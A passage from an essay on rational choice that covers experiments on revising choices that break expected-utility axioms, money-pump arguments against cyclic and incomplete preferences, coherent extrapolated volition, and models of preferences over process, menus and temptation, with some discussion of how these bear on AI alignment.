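| First lottery | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
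| Second lottery | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries give a 20% chance of €30, but the first gives a 42% chance of €9 and the second only 38%, so the first stochastically dominates the second. But someone who takes the first has a 20% chance of winning nothing and learning that the second would have paid €30. If she takes the second, she still gets €9 whenever the first would have paid €30. A person who chooses the second lottery to avoid that regret has not obviously made a mistake, since she may think the regret worse than a slightly lower chance of €9.

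### Reconsidering retirement investments

People may find it easier to judge an inconsistency when they see it in their own choices than when they compare those choices with an abstract rule. Benjamin and colleagues asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical retirement investments. The students saw the same investment plans in several formats, for example as two gambles in a row or as one gamble with the probabilities already multiplied. The researchers split the independence axiom into six simpler axioms, each requiring the same choice in two formats. When a student's choices differed, the computer showed her both and asked whether it made sense to choose differently.

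Of these students, 237 returned for a second session two to four weeks later. Over the two sessions, they made their choices agree in 46.0% of the conflicts they saw. They committed 22.4% of possible inconsistencies at the start and 8.4% at the end, and the share of possible cycles fell from 38.1% to 5.3%.

Reconsidering did not reduce violations of one of the six axioms. This axiom requires people to make the same choice at age 50 whether or not they turned down a safe investment at 35 to reach it. Students violated it 13.9% of the time at the start and 14.2% at the end. Some of them may care about how they reached a decision as well as the options it offers, which resembles a process preference. Benjamin and colleagues tested one explanation, that people take more risks after giving up a safe option, but about as many students became more cautious as became bolder.

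### Does revising a choice show that it was a mistake?

Participants may revise their choices because they think the experimenter wants them to. To test for this, Benjamin and colleagues also asked students to reconsider pairs of choices that were already consistent. The students changed only 1.9% of them, so being asked to reconsider does not by itself make people change their answers. But the test can't rule out pressure to be consistent, because students who felt it would also change conflicting choices and leave consistent ones alone.

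The control axioms are a better test, because a participant who simply defers to rules should also defer to a senseless one. Nielsen and Rehbeck ran a second experiment online with 500 people, which focused on the independence axiom and its control. Far more people picked the axiom than the control (75% compared with 25%), so they did tell the two apart. But participants whose lottery choices violated a rule they had picked changed those choices to fit it 31% of the time, whether the rule was the axiom or the control.

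Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data from the original laboratory experiment one axiom at a time. For only two of the six axioms, transitivity and irrelevant alternatives, people revised their choices more for the real axiom than for its control. A new experiment with 451 people confirmed the result for irrelevant alternatives, though the effects were smaller. They found no evidence that people regard violations of the other four axioms as mistakes, but there are few data for some of these. For example, only seven violations involved the control for consistency, so a real difference could have gone unnoticed.

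Abstract rules may also appeal to people before they see what following them involves. Herweg and colleagues cite Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball's objection that a plausible rule is itself an argument for the axiom, and that Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants saw no argument against it. In the online experiment, people who scored below average on a test of careful reasoning changed their lottery choices to fit the independence axiom 36% of the time and dropped the axiom 17% of the time. For those who scored above average, the figures were 27% and 30%. This is only a correlation, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if careful thought led people to accept the axiom.

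Some revisions may show only that a person had no strong preference. One of Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants wrote that the choices that broke the rule were "the ones that troubled me most", and reported switching them all to fit it. If two lotteries seem about equally good, neither choice is a mistake, and a rule is a convenient way to pick one.

Benjamin and colleagues asked some of the students why they had revised their choices. In 45.7% of cases the students said their first choice had been a mistake, and in 38.4% they said answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues take the second answer to mean that the students came to understand their preferences better. It could equally mean that the questions gave them new preferences, in which case their first choices weren't mistakes. If reconsidering reveals what people wanted all along, their final choices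 in the two sessions should agree with each other more than their first choices did. Among students who saw the same sums of money both times, agreement was 72.5% for first choices and only slightly higher, 77.7%, for final choices.

Other people notice the conflict and leave it unresolved. Some may just be tired. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants left 31% of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity for a given axiom and 40% at the last, though that difference could be due to chance. In another version of the experiment, where people had to pay $1 to choose for themselves, the share rose from 33% to 65%. But when the Cornell students kept different choices, they said 56.8% of the time that the two situations differed enough to justify this. A person can also think an axiom is a good general guide and still make an exception.

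When students refused to rank options after choosing in a cycle, they said in 45.6% of cases that they did not know which option they preferred, and in only 15.0% that the options were equally good. Some of these cycles may therefore come from incomplete preferences.

### Which axioms do people give up?

People seem to give up independence more readily than transitivity. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants dropped independence in 16% of the cases where they had violated it, and transitivity in 5%. In the German group that saw the American layout, 74% of students endorsed transitivity at the start, but only 46% endorsed branch independence, a weaker axiom related to independence. These students also dropped transitivity in 31% of their 42 violations of it. In 64% they kept both the axiom and the choices that violated it, and they never changed their lottery choices to fit the axiom.

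Participants in the American experiment dropped stochastic dominance at a higher rate than any other axiom (21%), but this is probably misleading. Stochastic dominance was also the axiom that most participants had picked. When Herweg and colleagues listed the prizes so that the better lottery was easy to see, none of the 112 students violated it. People who dropped the axiom in the American experiment may not have noticed that one lottery was better.

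Whether two answers are inconsistent depends on what counts as the same question. None of Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants dropped the rule that identical questions should get the same answer. Herweg and colleagues tested a stronger rule, that people should treat two lotteries alike if they offer the same prizes with the same probabilities, even if the prizes depend on different random numbers. Their students dropped this rule in 10 of the 19 cases where they had violated it. The stronger rule excludes choosing a lottery to avoid regret, because regret depends on what the other lottery would have paid.

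Even when someone clearly wants to obey an axiom, an adviser can't tell from that which of her choices to correct. A person who chose A and D in Allais's problem can satisfy independence by switching to A and C, which is more cautious, or to B and D, which is bolder. The Cornell students tended to switch to the riskier option when they revised their choices, but an adviser who made that correction for everyone would be guessing about each person.

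## Would a fully reasonable person have a utility function?

Experiments can show which inconsistent choices people revise, but not which ones they must revise to be fully reasonable. Philosophers have tried to settle that by argument. The best-known argument is that a clever trader can get anyone with incoherent preferences to pay for something she could have had for free. This works well against cyclic preferences but is much weaker against incomplete ones, which no single utility function can represent.

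### Paying for what you already have

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson (2022) imagines an academic in 1955 who is offered a full professorship at $5,000. She would rather be an assistant professor at $6,000, because that job pays much more. She would rather be an associate professor at $5,500 than an assistant professor at $6,000, because the title is better and the pay only a little lower. For the same reason, she would rather be a full professor at $5,000 than an associate professor at $5,500.

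In a money pump, a professor pays a corrupt dean $20 to swap her full professorship for an assistant one, $20 to swap that for an associate one, and $20 to get the full professorship back. She now has the job she started with and is $60 poorer, and the dean can repeat the same trades.

Gustafsson doesn't find this version convincing, because the professor could avoid losing money for nothing by thinking ahead. Suppose she knows that the dean will offer exactly these three trades. She can predict that if she accepted the associate professorship, she would then pay to get the full professorship back, and would end up a full professor who has paid $60. She would rather be an assistant professor who has paid $20, so she stops after the first trade, having paid for a job she prefers to the one she had.

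A different scheme catches her even if she knows all of it in advance. The dean announces three offers, in this order, and says that the first one she accepts will be final:

1. She keeps the full professorship and pays him $20.
2. She becomes an associate professor and pays nothing.
3. She becomes an assistant professor and pays nothing.

If she refuses all three offers, she keeps the full professorship for free. But she works backwards from the last offer, the assistant professorship, which she would accept because she prefers it to the full one. Refusing the associate professorship would therefore make her an assistant professor, which she likes less, so she would accept the associate professorship. So refusing to pay the $20 would make her an associate professor. She would rather be a full professor with $20 less, so she pays. Gustafsson extends the scheme until she pays more than $1,000,000,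 provided that adding the same sum to every option doesn't change her preferences.

She might try to escape by resolving to refuse every offer. Gustafsson replies that when the dean offers the assistant professorship, she will want it, all things considered, and it would be irrational to refuse what she wants most. If she instead changes her preferences so that she no longer wants it, she escapes only because her preferences are no longer cyclic.

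Few people will ever meet such a dean. Gustafsson answers that whether someone is rational shouldn't depend on the situations she happens to face. Levy's better answer, in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, is that cyclic preferences are defective even if nobody exploits them. If the academic is offered all three contracts at once, she will prefer another job to whichever she picks, so her preferences can't settle the choice, which is what she needs them for.

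Gustafsson uses a similar scheme against violations of the independence axiom. Suppose, with sums like those in Allais's problem, that a man prefers a certain $1 million to a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million, but prefers a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. He owns a ticket with a 10% chance of $5 million, which depends on two draws. He has an 11% chance of getting through the first and then a 10-in-11 chance of winning the second. A dealer tells him that if he gets through the first draw, she will offer him $1 million for the ticket. He knows that he would accept, so the ticket is now in effect an 11% chance of $1 million, which he likes less. For $20, the dealer will promise not to make the offer. He pays, although he could have kept the ticket for free by refusing her offer.

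This looks less foolish than paying the dean. The man is protecting himself from a later choice that he disapproves of now, much as a smoker might pay a friend not to offer her cigarettes. Arguably, a person whose preferences fit together wouldn't need the protection. But the scheme works only if he follows a rule Gustafsson calls "Decision-Tree Separability", judging the $1 million offer by the options still open to him and ignoring how he came to have them. Benjamin and colleagues' students broke a similar rule about as often after reconsidering as before, so at least some people who think about such a rule don't accept it.

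### When neither option is better

Incomplete preferences are different from cyclic ones. Suppose a graduate has to choose between a teaching job and an engineering job. She knows a great deal about both, has thought about them for weeks, and prefers neither.

She might find the jobs equally good. If so, adding $500 to the engineer's salary would settle the matter, just as an extra dollar settles the choice between two envelopes that each contain $10. But she is just as torn with the raise. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument, and it is meant to show that she isn't indifferent between the jobs and that her preferences leave them unranked. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley gives the example of someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, who may find the choice no easier when a dollar is added to the egg.

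A defender of completeness could say that the graduate does have a ranking but hasn't discovered it. Gustafsson treats a preference as a disposition to rank two options if one compared them. On this view, completeness is less demanding than it looks, because people don't need to carry a list of all their preferences in their heads, just as a calculator doesn't need to store the answer to every sum. But the graduate has already compared her options without reaching an answer.

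One can still represent her preferences with numbers, as long as one uses more than one number for each job. Suppose she scores the jobs for meaning and for pay, and thinks that meaning should count for somewhere between 40% and 60% of the total:

| Job | Meaning | Pay | Total if meaning counts 40% | Total if meaning counts 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 8 | 4 | 5.6 | 6.4 |
| Engineer | 5 | 7 | 6.2 | 5.8 |
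| Engineer, small raise | 5 | 7.2 | 6.32 | 5.88 |
| Engineer, large raise | 5 | 9 | 7.4 | 6.6 |

The simplest method is to list the two scores separately, as a vector, and say that she prefers one job to another only if it scores at least as high on both and higher on one. This leaves teaching and engineering unranked, but it also implies that no raise could persuade her to leave teaching.

A set of utility functions represents her preferences better than a single one. Each weighting between 40% and 60% gives one utility function, and she prefers one job to another only if every function ranks it higher. Some functions rank teaching above engineering and others rank it below, even when engineering comes with the small raise. With the large raise, they all rank engineering higher. They also all rank engineering with a small raise above engineering without one.

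Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, mention a third method, giving each option a range of utilities. The range for engineering would then be 5.8 to 6.2, and the range for engineering with a small raise would be 5.88 to 6.32. If options with overlapping ranges count as unranked, this method wrongly implies that she has no preference for the raise.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments by Cettolin and Riedl (2019) and by Nielsen and Rigotti (2023) as evidence that people have incomplete preferences. Ordinary choices hide this because people have to pick something. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) show in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that a person who has to choose between options she can't compare may choose differently each time, and will then look irrational to a machine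 that learns from her choices.

### Can a trader exploit the gap?

Suppose the graduate has accepted the engineering job with a $500 signing bonus. A recruiter offers to swap it for the teaching job, and then to swap the teaching job for the engineering job without the bonus. Each time, she doesn't prefer the job she has to the one on offer, so she may accept. If she accepts both offers, she ends up with the same job and $500 less.

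However, nothing forces her to accept both trades. She could stop at the teaching job and have no cause for complaint. Gustafsson agrees that this makes it a poor scheme for an exploiter, but he thinks it still shows that the graduate made a mistake. Once she has swapped the engineering job with the bonus for the teaching job, he regards the lost option as a sunk cost that shouldn't affect what she does next, so it can't be irrational for her to take the engineering job without the bonus. The mistake must have been the first trade, because it could lead to something worse than what she had and couldn't lead to anything she preferred. He concludes that a rational person with incomplete preferences avoids such trades.

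He then turns this caution against her. Suppose she has the engineering job, and the recruiter announces four offers, of which the first she accepts is final:

1. She keeps the engineering job and pays $100.
2. She keeps the engineering job and pays $200.
3. She takes the teaching job and pays nothing.
4. She takes the teaching job and pays $100.

If she refuses them all, she keeps the engineering job for free. A difference of $100 or $200 isn't enough to make her rank the two jobs, so if she were offered the teaching job for $100, she might accept or refuse. When the recruiter offers her the same job for free, she would therefore take it, because refusing could cost her $100 and couldn't get her anything she prefers. So if she refused to pay $200, she would become a teacher. She doesn't rank that against being an engineer with $200 less, so she might pay or refuse. Refusing to pay $100 could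 then lead to her paying $200 and couldn't lead to anything she prefers, so she pays $100 for a job she already has.

Thornley replies that she can avoid all this with a simple policy of never choosing an option she likes less than one she has already turned down. In the two-trade scheme, she may swap the engineering job and its bonus for the teaching job. After that, she won't take the engineering job without the bonus, because she has already turned down that job with the bonus.

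The policy also defeats the four-offer scheme. If she has refused to pay $100 to keep her job, she won't pay $200. If she has refused the teaching job for free, she won't pay $100 for it. Refusing is no longer risky, so her caution gives her no reason to pay anything. She ends up with one of the two jobs and all her money.

Thornley also argues that the policy never makes her act against her preferences, provided that they are transitive and she knows what is coming. Suppose it did. She would have turned down some option X, and the policy would now forbid her to choose Y because it is worse than X, leaving only Z, which she likes even less than Y. By transitivity, Z is also worse than X, so all her remaining options would be worse than X. But if she had known this was coming, she wouldn't have turned down X.

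Gustafsson objects that such a policy lets a lost option influence a present choice. This is usually a fallacy, as when someone sits through a bad film because she paid for the ticket. But the filmgoer is doing something she would rather not do, which the graduate never does. The graduate has no preference between teaching and engineering without the bonus, and she uses what she gave up to decide a question that her preferences leave open. So it is hard to see what is irrational about the policy. It does have the drawback that she has to remember what she has refused. Each refusal also limits what she can accept later, so after many trades she could end up acting much as if she had ranked the jobs.

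AI researchers have often claimed that "coherence theorems" show that any agent without a utility function will sometimes choose a strategy that is worse, by its own preferences, than another it could have chosen. Thornley went through the theorems they cite and found none that proves this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't involve exploitation. The Complete Class Theorem is about strategies that are worse than an alternative in some circumstances and better in none, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

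Money-pump arguments are meant to justify the axioms themselves, but they depend on assumptions that one can reject, such as Decision-Tree Separability. Thornley adds that Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms all rely on completeness. That is true of the full-strength axioms, but the schemes with the dean and the lottery ticket don't rely on completeness, so Thornley's point doesn't undermine the case against cycles.

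Thornley was writing about what advanced AI systems will do, and he took no position on what rationality requires. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that a rational agent need not have complete preferences, which seems right. A reasonable person would want to get rid of a cycle in her preferences, because it leaves her unable to choose and open to exploitation, but a gap need not harm her.

### Values before preferences

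Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also question whether preferences are the right place to start. A preference records only that someone ranks one thing above another. People usually have reasons for their rankings, which draw on values such as honesty, beauty or health. Two people may prefer the same film to another, the first because it is better made and the second because it is shorter. If we knew only that preference, we couldn't tell that they would disagree about a short, badly made film.

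Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling a decision in three steps. The person judges the options by each of her values separately, weighs the values against one another as far as she can, and acts on the result, even if that leaves some options unranked. For example, she may have to choose between a democratic country where she risks poverty and a richer one without political freedom. A utility function would give each country a number even if she had never worked out how much money would make up for losing her political freedom.

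They raise two further objections to expected utility as a standard of rationality. First, people can use it as a guide to pursuing their preferences but not to which preferences are worth having, so it can't help someone decide whether equality is worth giving up for efficiency. Second, it may be impossible to follow. They cite a result by Camara (2022) that, for a large class of utility functions, no agent can feasibly compute choices that satisfy the axioms. An agent with limited time may do better with rules of thumb that sometimes conflict.

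They accept utility functions for some choices. When people buy groceries, they are usually willing to trade quality against cost, so a single score can represent what they want well enough. Problems arise when a system applies one score across a person's whole life. If an AI assistant ranked the graduate's two careers when she had not, it might steer her towards one and present this as giving her what she wanted.

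They propose instead to align AI systems with standards suited to their social role, which the people affected should negotiate and agree on. For a general-purpose assistant, the standard would be the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant would admit when it was unsure what its user wanted. When it couldn't tell which option was better for her, it would help her make an informed choice and leave the decision to her. It would let her values change without manipulating them, and might refuse to help her harm others.

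This answers the graduate's problem well but helps less with the smoker who wants to quit. A good assistant is supposed to respect her values, sometimes over her immediate requests, but somebody still has to decide whether her desire for cigarettes or her wish to quit better reflects those values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that they have no definitive account of what good assistance requires. Whatever standard people agreed on, the assistant would still have to learn each user's preferences.

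### Pressure to become coherent

Even if a fully reasonable person doesn't need a utility function, practical incentives might push agents towards having one. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) describes three ways this could happen to an AI system. The agent may change its preferences after noticing that they conflict. Its makers may correct it, because the conflicts waste their money too. Or agents that waste less may outcompete it.

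Her example is a shopping assistant, Assistant-Bot. It agrees to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that includes morning classes, and then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week and can't go to the morning classes. Each step made sense to the bot because it wanted a gym membership, a better membership and more money, but it weighted these aims differently in each comparison. Since it prefers money to nothing, it has a reason to change how it makes such choices.

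Some critics object that a utility function can be found to fit any behaviour, so the bot may have wanted exactly this series of purchases. Grace answers that what matters is what goes on inside the agent. She compares two couples in parked cars, one chatting happily and the other unable to agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. Neither car is moving, but the couple who disagree will probably settle the argument eventually and drive off.

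Grace notes that the pressure to become coherent may be weak, since people have had hundreds of thousands of years to do so and still make Allais's choices. She also doubts that an incoherent creature must, by its own standards, want to become coherent, though she guesses that in practice it often would.

Thornley's policy shows another limit to this pressure. Grace's agents change because they waste resources, and a person who never accepts anything worse than what she has refused doesn't waste anything. In Grace's example, a creature will give anything from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one. If it gives fifteen for a red ball and then trades that ball back for ten, it has lost five. Grace expects such a creature to settle on a fixed exchange rate of about twelve. But it could also stop losing by remembering what it gave for the red ball and refusing to trade it for less. So this pressure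 is a good reason to expect agents to lose the cycles in their preferences, but a weaker reason to expect them to fill in every gap.

### What would people want on reflection?

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made the most ambitious version of the ideal-reflection claim in 2004, when he proposed that a powerful AI should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. For example, if someone chooses box A because she thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, there is a clear sense in which she wants box B.

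This proposal uses meta-preferences in two ways. People's wishes about who they want to be help determine what they would want, and the AI is supposed to extrapolate in the way people would wish it to. "Coherent" here means mainly that different people's extrapolated wishes agree, which is different from satisfying the four axioms, so a person could take part in such an agreement without having a utility function.

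The hope that reflection would also make each person's preferences coherent rests on meta-preferences like Savage's. Someone who wants her choices to fit together will remove any conflict she notices, and if she does this for long enough, none should be left.

But there may be several ways to remove a conflict. The academic prefers the full professorship to the associate one, the associate one to the assistant one, and the assistant one to the full one. She can break the cycle by reversing any one of these preferences. Suppose she considers two comparisons, trusts them, and works out the remaining one by transitivity:

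- If she starts with full over associate and associate over assistant, she ends up wanting the full professorship most.
- If she starts with associate over assistant and assistant over full, she ends up wanting the associate professorship most.
- If she starts with assistant over full and full over associate, she ends up wanting the assistant professorship most.

In each case she has transitive preferences, and she has relied only on comparisons she really made. Her wish to be transitive gives her no reason to prefer one result to another, but other meta-preferences might, for example if she thinks she cares too much about titles. So reflection can lead to the same result whatever path it takes, but only if her meta-preferences are detailed enough to settle the conflict and don't themselves change along the way.

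A person's meta-preferences may well change as he acts on them. A cautious man may conclude on reflection that he ought to be bolder. Once he is bolder, he may look back on some of his decisions and conclude that he ought to be more cautious. If so, more reflection would keep moving him between the two views. As far as is known, Yudkowsky's proposal allowed for extrapolations that were unpredictable or self-contradictory, and the AI was not supposed to rely on them.

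Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise a related problem. When someone's preferences change because she learns facts, as with the diamond, it makes sense to call the later preference better informed. But preferences also change for other reasons. Someone may take up an art to learn to appreciate it, and come to care about things that meant nothing to her before. Had she taken up a different art, she would care about different things, and neither set of preferences would be better informed than the other. A system that extrapolates her wishes would have to decide which of these lives to imagine for her.

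Nobody can carry out ideal reflection to see where it leads. In the closest evidence, a study by Benjamin and colleagues, reconsidering made students' choices only slightly more stable from one session to the next, though a few weeks of hypothetical investment questions are a poor substitute for ideal reflection.

A person could also finish reflecting and still not have a utility function. The graduate might think about her two careers for as long as she liked and conclude that there is no right rate at which to trade meaning against pay. Her preferences would then be stable, and she would endorse them, but they would be incomplete.

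A cautious way to use reflection is to count only the conclusions that someone would reach by every reasonable path. This treats the possible results of reflection like the graduate's set of utility functions, where she prefers one option to another only if every function ranks it higher. It leaves the academic's three jobs unranked, because the order of any two depends on the path she takes. But on every path she would rather keep her $20 than give it to the dean.

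## How can wanting an outcome but not wanting to be forced into it be represented?

The smoker who wants to quit, but doesn't want to be forced to, ranks quitting freely above smoking freely, and smoking freely above being forced to quit. This ranking is complete and transitive, so some utility function represents it. The difficulty is deciding what the function should assign numbers to.

### Outcomes that include the process

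Suppose a smoker would rather quit freely than smoke freely, but would rather smoke freely than be forced to quit. A utility function that depends only on whether she ends up quitting or smoking can't represent both preferences, because the first requires a higher number for "quit" and the second requires a higher number for "smoke".

A function of the end state and the process together can:

u(quit, freely) = 4, u(smoke, freely) = 0, u(quit, forced) = −3

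If these numbers are expected utilities, they also show which risks she would take. Suppose her doctor suggests a frank talk with her family. She thinks it will either persuade her to quit or alarm them so much that they lock her cigarettes away. If the chance of persuasion is p, the talk has an expected utility of 4p − 3(1 − p) = 7p − 3. Carrying on as she is has a utility of 0, so she should agree to the talk only if p is above 3/7, or about 43%.

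One could split these numbers into 4 points for quitting and −7 for force. That works only if force is equally bad whatever it makes her do. Under this split, being forced to smoke would score −7, but she may hate it much more than that. Giving each combination its own number avoids the assumption, but then somebody has to find out more numbers.

Amartya Sen made the same point by comparing a person who is fasting with one who is starving. The two may be in the same nutritional state, but the person who is fasting has chosen not to eat (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Sen's Capability Approach*). Sen therefore proposed judging how well people's lives go by what they are able to do and be, as well as by what they achieve. *Entitlements and Capabilities* (2021) applies this to food, where only the person who is fasting is able to be well nourished.

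Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, argued that preferences may depend on the process of choice, including who does the choosing. He used "culmination outcome" for the end state alone and "comprehensive outcome" for the end state together with how it came about. Preferences about process don't always favour choosing for oneself. A guest at a garden party may be delighted if the host leads her to the most comfortable chair, but unwilling to take it herself.

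Being forced can be bad both because it takes away a person's choice and because it imposes an outcome she would not have chosen. In *Human Rights and Capabilities*, Sen gives the example of Natasha, who suffers both harms when others confine her against her will. The smoker could suffer only the loss of choice. If her family locks her cigarettes away on the morning she has decided to quit, she gets the outcome she would have chosen, but she doesn't get to choose it.

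### What is a menu worth?

Force often works by taking options away. Economists have therefore studied preferences over menus, the sets of options a person can choose from. The family's intervention reduces the smoker's menu from {quit, smoke} to {quit}.

In standard economic theory, a menu is worth as much as the best option on it. Sen (1987), in *Freedom of Choice*, pointed out that if everything a shopper could afford disappeared except the basket of goods she was going to buy, the theory would count her as well off as before. Similarly, the menus {quit, smoke} and {quit} would be worth the same to a smoker who was going to quit anyway, so by the theory she would lose nothing when her family locked the cigarettes away.

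There are at least three reasons why someone might value the two menus differently. The first is that she may not know what she will want. In a model that David Kreps published in 1979, a person values a menu by considering each of the tastes she might turn out to have, and the best option on the menu for each. Suppose the smoker is waiting for a medical test, with a 10% chance of learning that she has only weeks to live. In that case she would rather smoke. If the option she wants is worth 5 to her and the other is worth 1, then:

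- {quit} is worth 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6
- {quit, smoke} is worth 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 5 = 5

In Kreps's model, an extra option never makes a menu worse, but it adds value only because the person choosing might use it. If she were certain to quit, being able not to quit would add no value. This treats freedom as a means to getting what one wants. Sen finds the same attitude in Milton Friedman, who defended freedom of choice mainly because it is productive, and contrasts it with James Buchanan's view that liberty also matters for its own sake.

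The second reason is that she may value having a choice even if she knows what she will choose. In 1990 Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu proposed three conditions for comparing how much freedom different menus offer:

- All menus with only one option offer the same freedom.
- Two options offer more freedom than one of them alone.
- Adding the same new option to two menus doesn't change which offers more freedom.

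Pattanaik and Xu proved that the only ranking that meets all three conditions is by number of options. {quit, smoke} therefore offers more freedom than {quit}, however sure she is to quit, but a menu of three brands of cigarette offers more freedom than either. They recognised this kind of problem. Someone who can travel by train gains a real choice when a red car becomes available, but someone who already has a blue car gains almost nothing. Sen objected that counting also ignores how good the options are, so three dreadful options would offer as much freedom as three splendid ones.

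Even a perfect measure of how much freedom a person has wouldn't show how much she wants it. Sen treats the extent of someone's freedom and its importance to her well-being as separate questions, and Pattanaik and Xu's conditions concern only the extent.

### When an extra option makes things worse

The third reason is temptation, which makes the smaller menu more attractive. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, modelled a person who chooses a menu in the morning and an option from it later in the day. Her preferences over menus have to satisfy completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence, together with a new axiom called Set Betweenness. This requires that if she likes menu A at least as much as menu B, then the menu that combines them is no better than A and no worse than B. They proved that her preferences meet these conditions exactly when the following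 formula represents them:

U(A) = max[u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y)

Each maximum is over the options on menu A. The function u gives the value of an option when it is the only one available, and v measures how tempting it is. She chooses the option with the highest u + v. The cost of self-control is the v of the most tempting option minus the v of the option she chooses.

Suppose that for the smoker u(quit) = 5, u(smoke) = 1, v(quit) = 0 and v(smoke) = 3. Then:

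- {quit} scores (5 + 0) − 0 = 5.
- {smoke} scores (1 + 3) − 3 = 1.
- {quit, smoke} scores 5 − 3 = 2. Quitting has a u + v of 5 and smoking has 4, so she quits, but resisting the cigarettes costs her 3.

If the cigarettes were more tempting, with v(smoke) = 5, smoking would have a u + v of 6 and she would give in. The larger menu would then score 6 − 5 = 1, the same as having no choice but to smoke.

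The table compares how the four approaches value her menus. The numbers are comparable within a row but not between rows.

| What matters about a menu | {quit} | {quit, smoke} |
|---|---|---|
| Only the best option | 5 | 5 |
| Flexibility (Kreps) | 4.6 | 5 |
| Number of options (Pattanaik and Xu) | 1 | 2 |
| Temptation (Gul and Pesendorfer) | 5 | 2 |

An older economic explanation of why people restrict their own choices, which began with Robert Strotz in 1955, is that a person's preferences change over time and her earlier self tries to constrain her later one. As Gul and Pesendorfer note, removing an option is then never a clear improvement, because the later self loses something she wants. In their own model, the smoker's preferences stay the same all day, so she is clearly better off without the cigarettes. The case for other people taking them away therefore depends partly on which model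 fits her. Her choice of menu can't show which one does, because a smoker who always gives in behaves the same way in both.

Set Betweenness also excludes some familiar kinds of temptation. Suppose the smoker is also trying not to drink, and doesn't know which craving she will have tonight. With only cigarettes in the house, or only wine, she has a good chance of avoiding temptation. With both, she is sure to be tempted, so the menu with both is worse than either alone. Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledged that temptation might be random, or might build up as options are added, but excluded such cases to stay close to the standard model. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini argued in *Temptation-Driven Preferences* (2009) that the axiom rules out plausible kinds of temptation.

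Fasting is a more basic problem for the model. Gul and Pesendorfer assume that an option a person doesn't choose can't make her better off. But a monk can't fast unless he could eat, so the food he refuses is part of what makes his fast worthwhile. Similarly, a smoker who wants to be someone who turns cigarettes down needs cigarettes to be available, but in the formula quitting can never score higher with cigarettes in the house than without them.

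### Choosing a smaller menu and having it imposed

The smoker may throw her cigarettes away, or pay a clinic to keep her from smoking, and still be furious if her family does either without asking. In each case she ends up with the menu {quit}. Gul and Pesendorfer's formula scores that menu 5 whoever chose it, so under the formula her family's intervention is an improvement from 2 to 5.

One could try to represent the difference as a preference between sets of menus. When she decides whether to keep cigarettes in the house, she chooses between two menus, {quit} and {quit, smoke}. When her family decides, {quit} is the only menu she can have. She might prefer the first situation because it lets her choose her menu. But the earlier problem recurs, because if only the best available menu mattered, she would choose {quit} in the first situation and be no better off than in the second.

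Going back a step also doesn't record who removed the option. If the only shop in her village burned down, she would be as unable to smoke as if her family had locked her cigarettes away, but she would have nobody to resent. Sen suggests that it is especially bad for one person to deliberately violate another's freedom, even when what people are able to do is much the same. He distinguishes "positive" freedom, what a person can actually do, from "negative" freedom, whether other people stop her. The fire reduces only her positive freedom, while her family reduces both.

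The simplest solution is to let the function depend on who chose the menu. Suppose it costs the smoker 6 points if someone removes her cigarettes against her will. Then:

- If she throws the cigarettes away herself, she scores 5.
- If she keeps them and resists, she scores 2.
- If she keeps them and smokes, she scores 1.
- If her family locks them away, she scores 5 − 6 = −1.

She now wants the smaller menu but would rather smoke than have it forced on her. Her ranking is the same as in the first example, with quitting freely at the top and being forced to quit at the bottom. Her attitude isn't contradictory, but menus alone can't represent it.

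### Whole histories

A menu describes one moment of choice, but process preferences may depend on a long series of events. The most general solution is to define the utility function on whole histories, so that it assigns a number to each complete sequence of events.

The essay *Preference conditional on circumstances and past preference satisfaction* gives the example of someone who wants an orange only if she has been eating apples all week. Suppose she prefers a week of six apples and one orange to seven apples or seven oranges. Adding up a fixed score for each day's fruit can't represent this preference, because the mixed week beats seven apples only if an orange scores more than an apple, and beats seven oranges only if an apple scores more than an orange. A function that scores the whole week can represent it by giving the mixed week the highest score.

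Designers of AI systems often add up scores over time, using a "Markovian reward" that depends only on the present situation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that such rewards can't express preferences that extend over time. They mention two alternatives. A "reward machine" keeps track of relevant past events and changes the scoring accordingly. For the smoker, it could record whether anyone had locked her cigarettes away, then score quitting at −3 if someone had and 4 if no one had. The other alternative is temporal logic, a formal language for conditions such as "she is free to smoke until she decides to stop".

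A history can also include what the person wants at each point, so a function on histories can represent meta-preferences. Suppose the woman with the fruit wants apples today and wrongly believes that she will want them tomorrow too. The essay suggests assessing her preferences over time instead of at a single moment, but it also notes that she may already have a more general wish to follow her different tastes at different times. The function can represent this wish by giving higher numbers to histories in which she eats what she wants each day. It can likewise give higher numbers to histories in which the smoker's craving fades.

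### If any behaviour fits

This flexibility leads to the main objection. If we can describe outcomes as finely as we like, we can find a utility function for any behaviour, so saying that someone has one means nothing.

No utility function on three professorships can represent the academic whose preferences among them form a cycle. But we can treat "full professor, having turned down an associate post" and "full professor, having turned down an assistant post" as different outcomes, and do the same for the other two jobs. This gives six outcomes, each of which appears in only one of her comparisons. We can then give the higher number to the outcome she prefers in each comparison, which removes the cycle.

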